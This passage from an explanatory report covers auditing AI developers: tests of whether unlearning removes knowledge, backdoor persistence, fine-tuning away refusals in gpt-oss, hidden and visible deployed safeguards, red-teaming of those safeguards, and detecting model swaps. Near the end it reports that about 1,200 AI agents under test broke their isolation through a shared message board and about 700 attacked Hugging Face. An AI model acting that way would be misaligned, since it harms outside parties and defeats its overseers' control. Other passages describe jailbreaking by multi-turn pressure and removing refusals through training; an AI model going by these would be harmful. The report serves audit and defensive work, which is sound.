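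Such a model would have to be built deliberately, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar problem in a real image classifier. They planted a backdoor, so that images with a certain trigger got the wrong label, and then edited one layer to remove it. The trigger then worked only 1.5–7.8% of the time, but the backdoor was still stored in earlier layers, and one to ten training steps brought it back. A clean model given the same training barely reacted to the trigger.

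This matters only if an attacker gets the weights. People who use the chat app can't reconnect a hidden feature, so the combined model is as safe as the retrained one when they use it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest comparing the model, layer by layer, with several models retrained without the data. Some trace of the data is acceptable, because even a retrained model can partly recognise the missing material from its resemblance to other things. If a probe finds much more in the audited model than in the retrained ones, the audited model probably retains information from the data. For a leading language model, however, this would require retraining several comparison models, which nobody wants to pay for.

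A relearning test is cheaper. The auditor fine-tunes the model on virology and measures how quickly the ability appears. Fast learning suggests that the model already had the ability and was suppressing it, but a capable model may also learn virology quickly from scratch. Suppose a model that suppresses virology has a 90% chance of passing a virology exam after 500 steps, and an equally capable model that never learned it has a 45% chance. If the auditor initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely and the model passes, the auditor should put the chance of suppression at 67%. If the second model had only a 5% chance of passing, the figure would be 95%. The auditor usually doesn't know the second model's chance of passing, because measuring it requires a model that never learned virology.

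Measurements on individual facts suggest that prior knowledge speeds up a model's learning but isn't required for it. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model relearned facts faster than it learned closely matched facts it had never seen. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a standard list of medical terms. At its fastest, in a single pass through the data, the model learned 21.1% of the terms it already had some hidden knowledge of, compared with 9.7% of the terms it had none of.

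### Testing facts the training didn't include

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that depends less on speed. The tester splits the facts that a model should have forgotten into two groups, fine-tunes the model on the first and tests it on the second. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. If the model then answers questions about the second group correctly, it must already have had that information before the fine-tuning.

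This follows from their definition of removal. If a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model made the same way in a world where the organization was founded in 1949. Fine-tuning the model on the dates of other events therefore can't restore the correct year.

They report the result as a recovery rate:

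recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the second group after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model on the second group after the same fine-tuning

Researchers tested whether fine-tuning could recover facts that unlearning methods were meant to remove from a model. They mainly used a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning it on 628 questions and testing it on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, every unlearning method they tried had a recovery rate of at least 88%, provided that the method hadn't badly damaged the model's other knowledge, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

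Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that unlearning can look more thorough on facts recently added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. Many evaluations use added facts because researchers then know exactly what the model learned, so these evaluations may make unlearning methods look better than they are.

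For the virology model, an auditor could fine-tune on 800 isolated facts and test on 200 others. The hard part would be choosing facts that are isolated, because much of virology is connected. Someone who learns how one virus enters a cell, for example, can make a good guess about its relatives. The auditor should also repeat the procedure with invented facts. If fine-tuning on some invented facts raises the model's score on the others, the training has taught it how to guess on this kind of test.

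The choice of training text can change the result. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text about different people in the same format restored forgotten answers, but text about the same people in a different format didn't. An auditor who used the wrong format might conclude that the knowledge was missing. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology papers also restored knowledge of cyberattacks. Since biology papers don't teach cyberattacks, this is strong evidence that the model had only suppressed that knowledge.

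Some unlearning methods withstand further training better than others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed five topics from a model and fine-tuned it on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. But a different relearning test in the same study raised an unlearned model's score to 58%, so resistance to one kind of training doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

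Slow relearning can also mean the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two versions of a common unlearning method regained 27 and 30 percentage points on tests of hazardous knowledge after modest fine-tuning. Other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. Some developers deliberately make their models harder to fine-tune, which also slows relearning. An auditor can check for both causes by teaching the model a harmless new subject and seeing whether it learns at a normal speed.

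Even with a retrained model for comparison, results can vary by subject. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators after unlearning with ones retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearned models regained less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but every unlearned model regained more on celebrity faces. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that worked for chemistry will also work for virology.

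### Audits of unlearning

Privacy law gives developers another reason to make models forget, since people can ask companies to delete their data. Auditors often check these deletions with membership inference. They calculate the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random deleted text above a random text the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two groups, and many researchers take this as a sign of forgetting.

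Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show that an audit of the finished model can reject a perfect deletion. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies without 200 of them. Since the fresh copies had never been fine-tuned on those 200 texts, the AUC should have been close to 0.5. With excerpts from books, it was as low as 0.122, which would have failed the audit.

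The likely cause was a poor choice of comparison texts. The deleted excerpts came from books the original model had probably seen in pretraining, while the comparison excerpts came from books it probably hadn't. For one model, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison excerpts with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted texts, and the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. Such a mismatch could also make a failed deletion look successful.

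The AUC test is first checked on a retrained model before it is used to judge anything else. An unlearning method then has to pass three more checks. The AUC must be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's predictions of the deleted texts must move at least half as far as retraining would move them, while its predictions of the other texts barely change. Its general ability to predict text must not get much worse. The AUC test proved valid for one combination of texts and model, and on that combination none of the three methods tested passed in any configuration. An audit based only on the AUC would have accepted some badly damaged models.

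This approach works for fine-tuning because fine-tuning is cheap to repeat. It is much harder to apply to pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. Outside auditors also usually can't get the pretraining data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes that developers make deletion easier to verify. None of the eleven existing methods it examines does well on all four of its criteria: forgetting, preserving other knowledge, resisting membership inference and giving an auditor evidence of deletion. The proposed method adds a signal that lets an auditor tell the deleted texts from others by comparing the model before and after deletion. It hides this signal from ordinary users. Because the developer creates the signal, it is better evidence that the developer ran a deletion procedure on those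 texts than that the information is gone from the model.

Membership tests, which check whether a particular document was in a model's training data, are the wrong measure for a virology audit because a model can retain no trace of one paper and still have learned everything in it from other sources.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to find out what an attacker could do with a filtered model comes from a developer, OpenAI, which released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, by reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

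In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained it to solve biology problems and use a web browser.

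The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored higher than the human experts on those questions, but it still scored below them on finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The nonprofit SecureBio ran further tests and found that on average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. In a wider assessment that included red-teaming and longer design tasks, SecureBio found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight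 models.

OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One result was a new test based on laboratory procedures that aren't available online.

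The study by Wallace and colleagues gives a lower limit on what a well-funded attacker could achieve, not the worst case its title refers to. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that they never trained the model on the documents the filter had removed. They suggest that training on those documents might have made it more capable.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues also tried to find out whether reducing the biology data had made a difference. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, another of its models, which does about as well on general tests. The team gave o4-mini the same training against refusals and compared the two models on biology.

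The researchers expected o4-mini to do better but found no clear gap, and concluded that cutting the data had no substantial effect. They also suggested that an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

The comparison is weak evidence about filtering. Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because the remaining half may contain most of the same facts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous material, since Wallace and colleagues describe the difference between the models only in terms of the halved datasets.

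The models also differ in other ways. According to the model card, gpt-oss answered 16.8% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, against 23.4% for o4-mini, but did much better than o4-mini on a test of health conversations. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with a focus on science, among other subjects. If gpt-oss was stronger in medicine for reasons unrelated to the filter, that strength could have hidden a loss of biological knowledge.

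Web browsing could have hidden a loss of knowledge as well. The model card shows that both models could browse during at least one of the main biology tests, so gpt-oss could have looked up facts missing from its weights. Chance may also have affected the results, because the margin of error on some tests was several percentage points.

The comparison therefore doesn't contradict the study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models that differed only in the filter and found a clear drop. OpenAI could have done the same. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The smaller one needed just over a tenth as many, so training a copy on unfiltered data would have cost about $900,000, less than the computing budget Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker.

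## Checking the safeguards in the deployed product

An auditor who has tested the invented developer's weights knows what the model can do, but not what responses chat app users will get. The developer can serve the same weights with different classifiers, instructions and rerouting rules, and can change any of these without retraining the model.

### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, which look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of leading AI models, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in the app, a weaker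 model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Working attacks on part of the Firefox browser | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

The classifiers hardly matter on ordinary software repairs. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 scores ten times as high as Opus 4.8, but an auditor who tested either model would not have tested the public product, Fable 5. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tests because the classifiers consistently flag them. On another test of attack skills, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The stronger model could have done useful work by then, so an auditor would want to measure Fable 5's score directly.

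In the command-line test, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of the trials. If those trials had matched Opus 4.8's average and the others had matched Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 87% instead of the 84.3% it did score. Chance may explain part of the gap. The classifiers may also have flagged harder tasks more often, or the switch may have disrupted the work.

Most of Anthropic's checks for bad behaviour used the model without its safeguards. An AI investigator ran about 2,900 sessions with Mythos 5 and only about 440 with Fable 5 behind its safeguards. More than half of the Fable 5 conversations fell back to Opus 4.8.

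Two products that use the same model can also behave differently because their system prompts differ. Anthropic found that the new model was worse in some respects than its predecessor at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. A business that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so its users might still get the worse answers.

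### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The original card also described a safeguard against helping people develop leading language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), before Anthropic changed it. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It might alter the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or attach a small set of extra weights. Anthropic wrote that users would not see this. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

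The launch announcement listed the other safeguards but left this one out, according to the blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Readers had to find it on page 13 of a card of more than 300 pages.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms.

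Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Some critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for research in the public interest. Others objected mainly to the secrecy and, in Fortune's (2026) summary, held that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

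Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust would have taken longer, and that it could target an invisible one more narrowly and so release the model quickly with few false alarms. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did.

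Anthropic's original argument has some merit, because someone who can see when a safeguard acts can keep rewording a request until it doesn't. Broad filters also catch harmless questions. Fable 5's visible safeguards, for example, downgraded a journalist who asked, "What is protein?" But auditors use the same kind of probing to learn how often a safeguard fails, and they can't do that if its actions are hidden.

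Anthropic updated the card on June 11. Its changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, and a section on the model's welfare mentions that those safeguards modified the model's capabilities while it was running. The card no longer describes them in detail, so an auditor should save a dated copy of every document a claim depends on. The card can also describe a change before it reaches the product. Anthropic announced that this change would start that week and reach part of the API a few days later, so a tester on June 11 couldn't assume that every interface already matched the new text.

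### What an outsider could have found without the card

If Anthropic had never mentioned the safeguard, ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it. The safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 10,000 typical requests would get about three weakened answers, which would look like the mediocre answers any model sometimes gives.

A tester who suspected that a safeguard was lowering the model's performance on requests about training language models could send only requests of that kind. If the model solved 80% of these tasks normally and 70% with the safeguard on, the tester would need about 290 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is affordable, but the tester would also need a version of the model without the safeguard. One of the partners with access to Mythos 5 might have been able to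 make the comparison, but most outsiders couldn't.

An outsider could instead give Fable 5 the same programming problem twice, described once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. If the results were consistently worse with the first description, the tester would know that the wording mattered but not why, since a model may be worse at one kind of task. To establish that Anthropic had deliberately caused the difference, the tester would need the company's records or access to the serving software.

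A cruder safeguard would have been easier to notice. Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. With the visible version, a single flagged request reveals that the safeguard exists.

### Recording the conditions of each test

For every request to the invented developer's product, the auditor should save:

- the date, time and exact model version
- the interface, type of account and language
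- the system prompt and any earlier messages
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and reasoning effort
- the tools available, and whether the model used them
- the full response, including any error code or notice that another model answered

Details that seem irrelevant can change a test result. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a small language model train faster. For several releases, Anthropic ran this test on rented machines without specifying the processor. When it repeated the test on one type of processor, Opus 4.7's result rose from a 35-fold speedup to a 51-fold one, while Opus 4.5's barely changed. Someone comparing the old figures could have mistaken a difference in hardware for a difference between models.

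### Testing each interface separately

The same flagged request can have different results on different interfaces. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) says that its apps automatically pass the request to the latest Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks it by default and gives a reason, although business customers can choose to have another model answer. On some other interfaces, customers can't turn off the fallback to another model.

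If the invented developer used the same arrangement, an auditor who tested only the API would record a block where an app user would get an answer from a second model. That model might have substantial knowledge of virology, so the auditor would have to test it as well.

A dispute over chatbots' answers about voting shows what happens when testers mix interfaces. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI products tested on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Its founder, Page Gardner, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

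McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the results for NPR on November 2. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active because the testers had used an API for part of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, the nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

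Both could be right, because the web version may have safeguards that the API lacks, but these may do little for the accuracy of dates and deadlines. To settle the matter, the testers would need to send the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publish the comparison. They would need about 310 questions on each interface to distinguish an error rate of 33% from one of 23%.

They should also record when Claude searched the web. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms, respectively. A business that uses the API without a search tool gets answers from training data that may predate the candidates' campaigns. The answers in the nonprofit's study averaged about ten citations each, so search was clearly working for many of them, but an average over seven products doesn't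 show whether Claude searched.

The issue Anthropic raised had come up before, when Proof News got different answers from the same model through its API and its chatbot. Proof News also reported that Anthropic and Meta did not extend the election safeguards on their chatbots to their APIs.

Safeguards can also vary by language. In the nonprofit's study, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An auditor who tested the virology filter only in Spanish might overestimate how often the product refuses in English.

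The length of the conversation also affects the result of a test. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all of them declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned being in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative test user. A test that stopped after the first message would have recorded no failures.

Restrictions on testers can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Anthropic ran a public contest to break the cyber safeguards, using Opus 4.8 with protections similar to Fable 5's. In about 100,000 attempts, participants broke them for only two specific tasks. They couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards directly, found a way to get answers to single harmful requests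 within a few hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get complete attacks. An attacker with API access is in some ways closer to the institute's position than to the contestants'.

### Detecting a swapped or altered model

A company that serves an open-weight model could secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the model the company claims to use. The paper reports trials on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it.

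The auditor sends 200 different prompts and measures how surprising the claimed model finds each answer. As with the loss in membership inference, a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score of an answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Suppose the expected total surprise of an answer under the claimed model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5. If the actual total is 58, z = (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6. The claimed model would seldom produce an answer with a z-score above 3.

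Honest companies' choices of temperature and other settings also affect how surprising answers are, and tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores average roughly zero, recalculates the scores at that temperature, and counts the answers still above 3.

To set a limit on the number of answers scoring above 3, the auditor runs the claimed model with a range of legitimate settings. Suppose that, for each setting, at least 95% of honest batches contain no more than four such answers. If the company has replaced 10% of the 200 answers, 20 come from the other model. If 11 of those 20 score above 3, the total is far above four, and the auditor reports a probable swap.

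When the researchers tried the method on 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on one chip. The table shows how often the method detected various substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B when the services used their usual settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
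| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model served by different companies, so a clean result doesn't rule out a swap. In the last row, doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help when the company replaced 10% of the answers.

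An outsider can't use this test on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. An auditor could run it if the developer hosted a reference copy on its own servers. The auditor would first have to exclude answers that came with a fallback notice, since the test would correctly identify them as another model's.

The method could also miss the removal of some safeguards, because it deliberately ignores changes that a company could make for legitimate reasons, including a different default system prompt. For the virology app, the system prompt may be the safeguard. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a stricter approach that counts any observable difference from the reference model, including one due to fine-tuning or added instructions. It scores the service's answer to a prompt and many answers from the reference model, then ranks the service's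 answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

The strict rank test can flag normal differences between honest services. *API-TAIL* reports that when the test was adjusted to tolerate those differences, it detected none of the main 10% swaps with 200 requests. An auditor who knows the approved settings can hold them fixed and use the stricter version. The prompts should also look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest company could recognise them and send them to the correct model.

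Neither test would have revealed Anthropic's silent safeguard if the auditor had sent only ordinary requests. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so a sample of 200 would usually contain no affected answers. To detect it, the auditor would have to choose prompts on the sensitive subject and compare the product's answers with the bare model's answers to the same prompts.

### Retesting after an update

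An audit describes the product on the days of the test. The filter flagged "What is protein?" on a Wednesday but allowed it later the same week. The question was tried only once each time, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had changed the filter or the result varied by chance. By the time NPR published its story, Anthropic had changed the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve answers to people who wanted voting advice. Repeating NPR's questions on the website would test a different product, while repeating them through the API might show no change.

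Some changes are automatic. According to Fable 5's card, flagged requests fall back to the most recent Opus model, so the release of a new one could change the answers to those requests even if Anthropic did not change Fable 5. Web search can change an answer even when nobody has updated anything. The election researchers found that in October the AI products suddenly cited social media much less than before.

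The invented developer should therefore have to notify the auditor of any change to the weights, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds, tools, exemptions or fallback model. The auditor should also repeat a fixed set of requests at irregular intervals, in case the developer forgets to report a change or doesn't consider it important. The auditor should add some new requests each time so that the developer can't tune the product to the fixed set.

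Suppose the product refused 950 of 1,000 hazardous requests in the audit and 920 of 1,000 a month later. If the requests are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the auditor should investigate. With only 100 requests each time, the same drop from 95% to 92% could easily be due to chance.

### Signed evidence from the servers

Repeated tests still leave gaps, and a developer could treat the auditor's requests differently from everyone else's. Attested serving would give users evidence about each connection. It relies on the same trusted hardware that developers might use to verify training. For the invented chat app, it could work like this:

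1. The auditor tests a particular combination of weights, serving software, system prompt and classifier, then publishes a hash of each part.
2. The developer loads that combination into the sealed area of a server, and the chip computes the hashes again.
3. A user's app sends the server a new random number. The chip returns a signed report that includes the number and the hashes, so the developer can't reuse an old report.
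4. The app checks the signature and compares the hashes with the auditor's list. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only the sealed area can read it.

If the developer swapped the model or removed the classifier, the hashes would no longer match. An auditor could use the same reports to confirm that a later test ran on the approved version, instead of guessing from the style of the answers.

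The report covers only what the chip measures. If the classifier runs on a separate server, the developer could switch it off without affecting the hashes. The developer could do the same with a silent safeguard if the software loads the safeguard's extra instructions or weights after the chip has made the report. The auditor therefore has to read the serving software and confirm that it can't load anything unmeasured. The reports also have to cover every fallback model. Even then, web search will bring in pages that nobody approved.

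The weaknesses Ansari describes in trusted hardware for training matter here too. A leading model needs many chips to answer a request, so a sealed area on one of them isn't enough. A valid signature, like a proof that a filter ran, doesn't show that the classifier works well.

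## Commissioning and reading a third-party audit

After checking the hypothetical developer's claims, an auditor has separate results for the data, the training run, the finished model and the product, but the client usually wants a single opinion on whether the developer's statement is true.

An auditor's conclusion that the virology filter worked depends on at least four findings: the filter missed few hazardous documents, the developer trained the released model on the filtered data and nothing else, the model hadn't learned virology in an earlier run, and the tests of the finished model would have revealed any virology it knew. If the auditor is 95% sure of each finding, the chance that all four are right may be only about 80%. If the auditor checked three of them and took the developer's word for the fourth, the whole conclusion depends on that unchecked claim.

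### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how thoroughly an auditor checked and how much the auditor assumed. At levels 1 and 2, an auditor can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. Levels 3 and 4 add methods for detecting deception.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Main methods | What the auditor could still miss |
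|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; the developer's written statements; key staff | Private tests, limited red-teaming, review of documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems with all safeguards removable; samples of logs; part of the training data; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's own tests, extensive red-teaming, looking for sandbagging, confirming that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
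| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, study of the models' internal workings, a search for undisclosed training, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or the hardware, or collusion between several parties |
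| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | Signed evidence from chips, destructive testing of sample chips, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new ways of evading the checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

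Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they wrote that level 1 was achievable and that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They didn't consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet, but thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if developers and funders invested soon. Those dates look optimistic for a claim about training data, because nobody has reported using a proof of training data on a leading model.

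The proposal comes from people who want more auditing. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before launching AVERI, an institute that promotes audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several of the paper's other contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and would presumably get more work if audits became common. These interests are a reason to be careful with the recommendation that everyone should buy an audit, though they don't make the levels less useful for describing one.

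### The strongest conclusion at each level

For the virology filter, an auditor with favourable results could write something like this at each level. The results are invented.

1. Level 1: "We sent version 4.1 1,000 hazardous requests with its classifiers switched off and received no hazardous answers. The developer told us that filter 7 ran on every source. We did not check this."
2. Level 2: "We reran filter 7 on samples from 10 of the developer's 60 sources, and the results matched its logs. The filter caught 95% of a test set that our own virologists chose. With its refusals removed, version 4.1 scored 40% on our virology exam. The app was running version 4.1 when we tested it."
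3. Level 3: "We searched all the training data and estimate that 1,000 to 5,800 hazardous documents remain. The training records and our replays indicate that the developer trained version 4.1 on this data, starting from random weights. We found no undisclosed training run above the agreed size. Fine-tuning the model on 800 isolated virology facts did not restore 200 others."
4. Level 4: "We would reach the same conclusions even if the developer had tried to deceive us, because signed records from its chips account for all its computing."

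Refusal training alone could explain the level 1 result. The level 2 auditor has to assume that the other 50 sources resemble the 10 in the sample, and that the developer isn't hiding another source.

No auditor on this list could say how much the filter lowered the model's score. Brundage and colleagues don't list training a comparison model as a method at any level, so a client who wants that number would have to ask for it separately. For the invented model, one comparison run would cost about $100 million, far more than the audit. Even at level 4, the auditor couldn't promise that the model would never help anyone make a dangerous virus.

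Brundage and colleagues give each audit a single level. A client would often learn more from a level for each conclusion, since an auditor might examine the filter for months but check the classifier only briefly.

### Setting the scope

An accurate audit can still miss what matters. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), a digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

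Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only a developer's most visible or best-behaved product. The invented developer might also have a version without a classifier that its staff use, a custom version for a vaccine company and an older model still available through the API. If the client wants to know whether the developer controls hazardous virology, the contract should cover all of them. If the budget covers only the chat app, the auditor should state what the audit left out and why.

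If the developer refuses without good reason to show the auditor one of its data sources, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do. The auditor should also be free to choose the methods and widen the scope if something suspicious turns up.

The auditor should write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that the filter catches 91% of hazardous documents may decide that this is close enough to the 95% the developer claimed. The developer should also agree not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them, or the next audit will need new ones.

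### Staff, time and money

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the largest costs depend on the claim being checked. Six people working for three months at $400,000 a year each would cost $600,000, which fits a level 2 budget. Replaying 10% of the invented model's training updates would add $10 million, so the estimate of several million dollars a year for level 3 probably doesn't include replays on that scale.

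Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. For the virology filter, that means at least a virologist, someone who builds large datasets, someone who trains large models and a security specialist. The developer's staff will also need time to explain their systems, so the contract should name the people who will be available.

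### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose fee depends on a favourable result has a conflict of interest. A fixed fee removes that conflict, but the auditor may still hope for more work from the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3, and they called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

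Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that earns the same fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and there are few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of client.

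Auditors' personal finances matter too, because many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They suggest that people who recently worked for a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

The evaluator METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore depends on those companies' goodwill.

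### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

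Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR published its findings four weeks after agreeing the scope with OpenAI.

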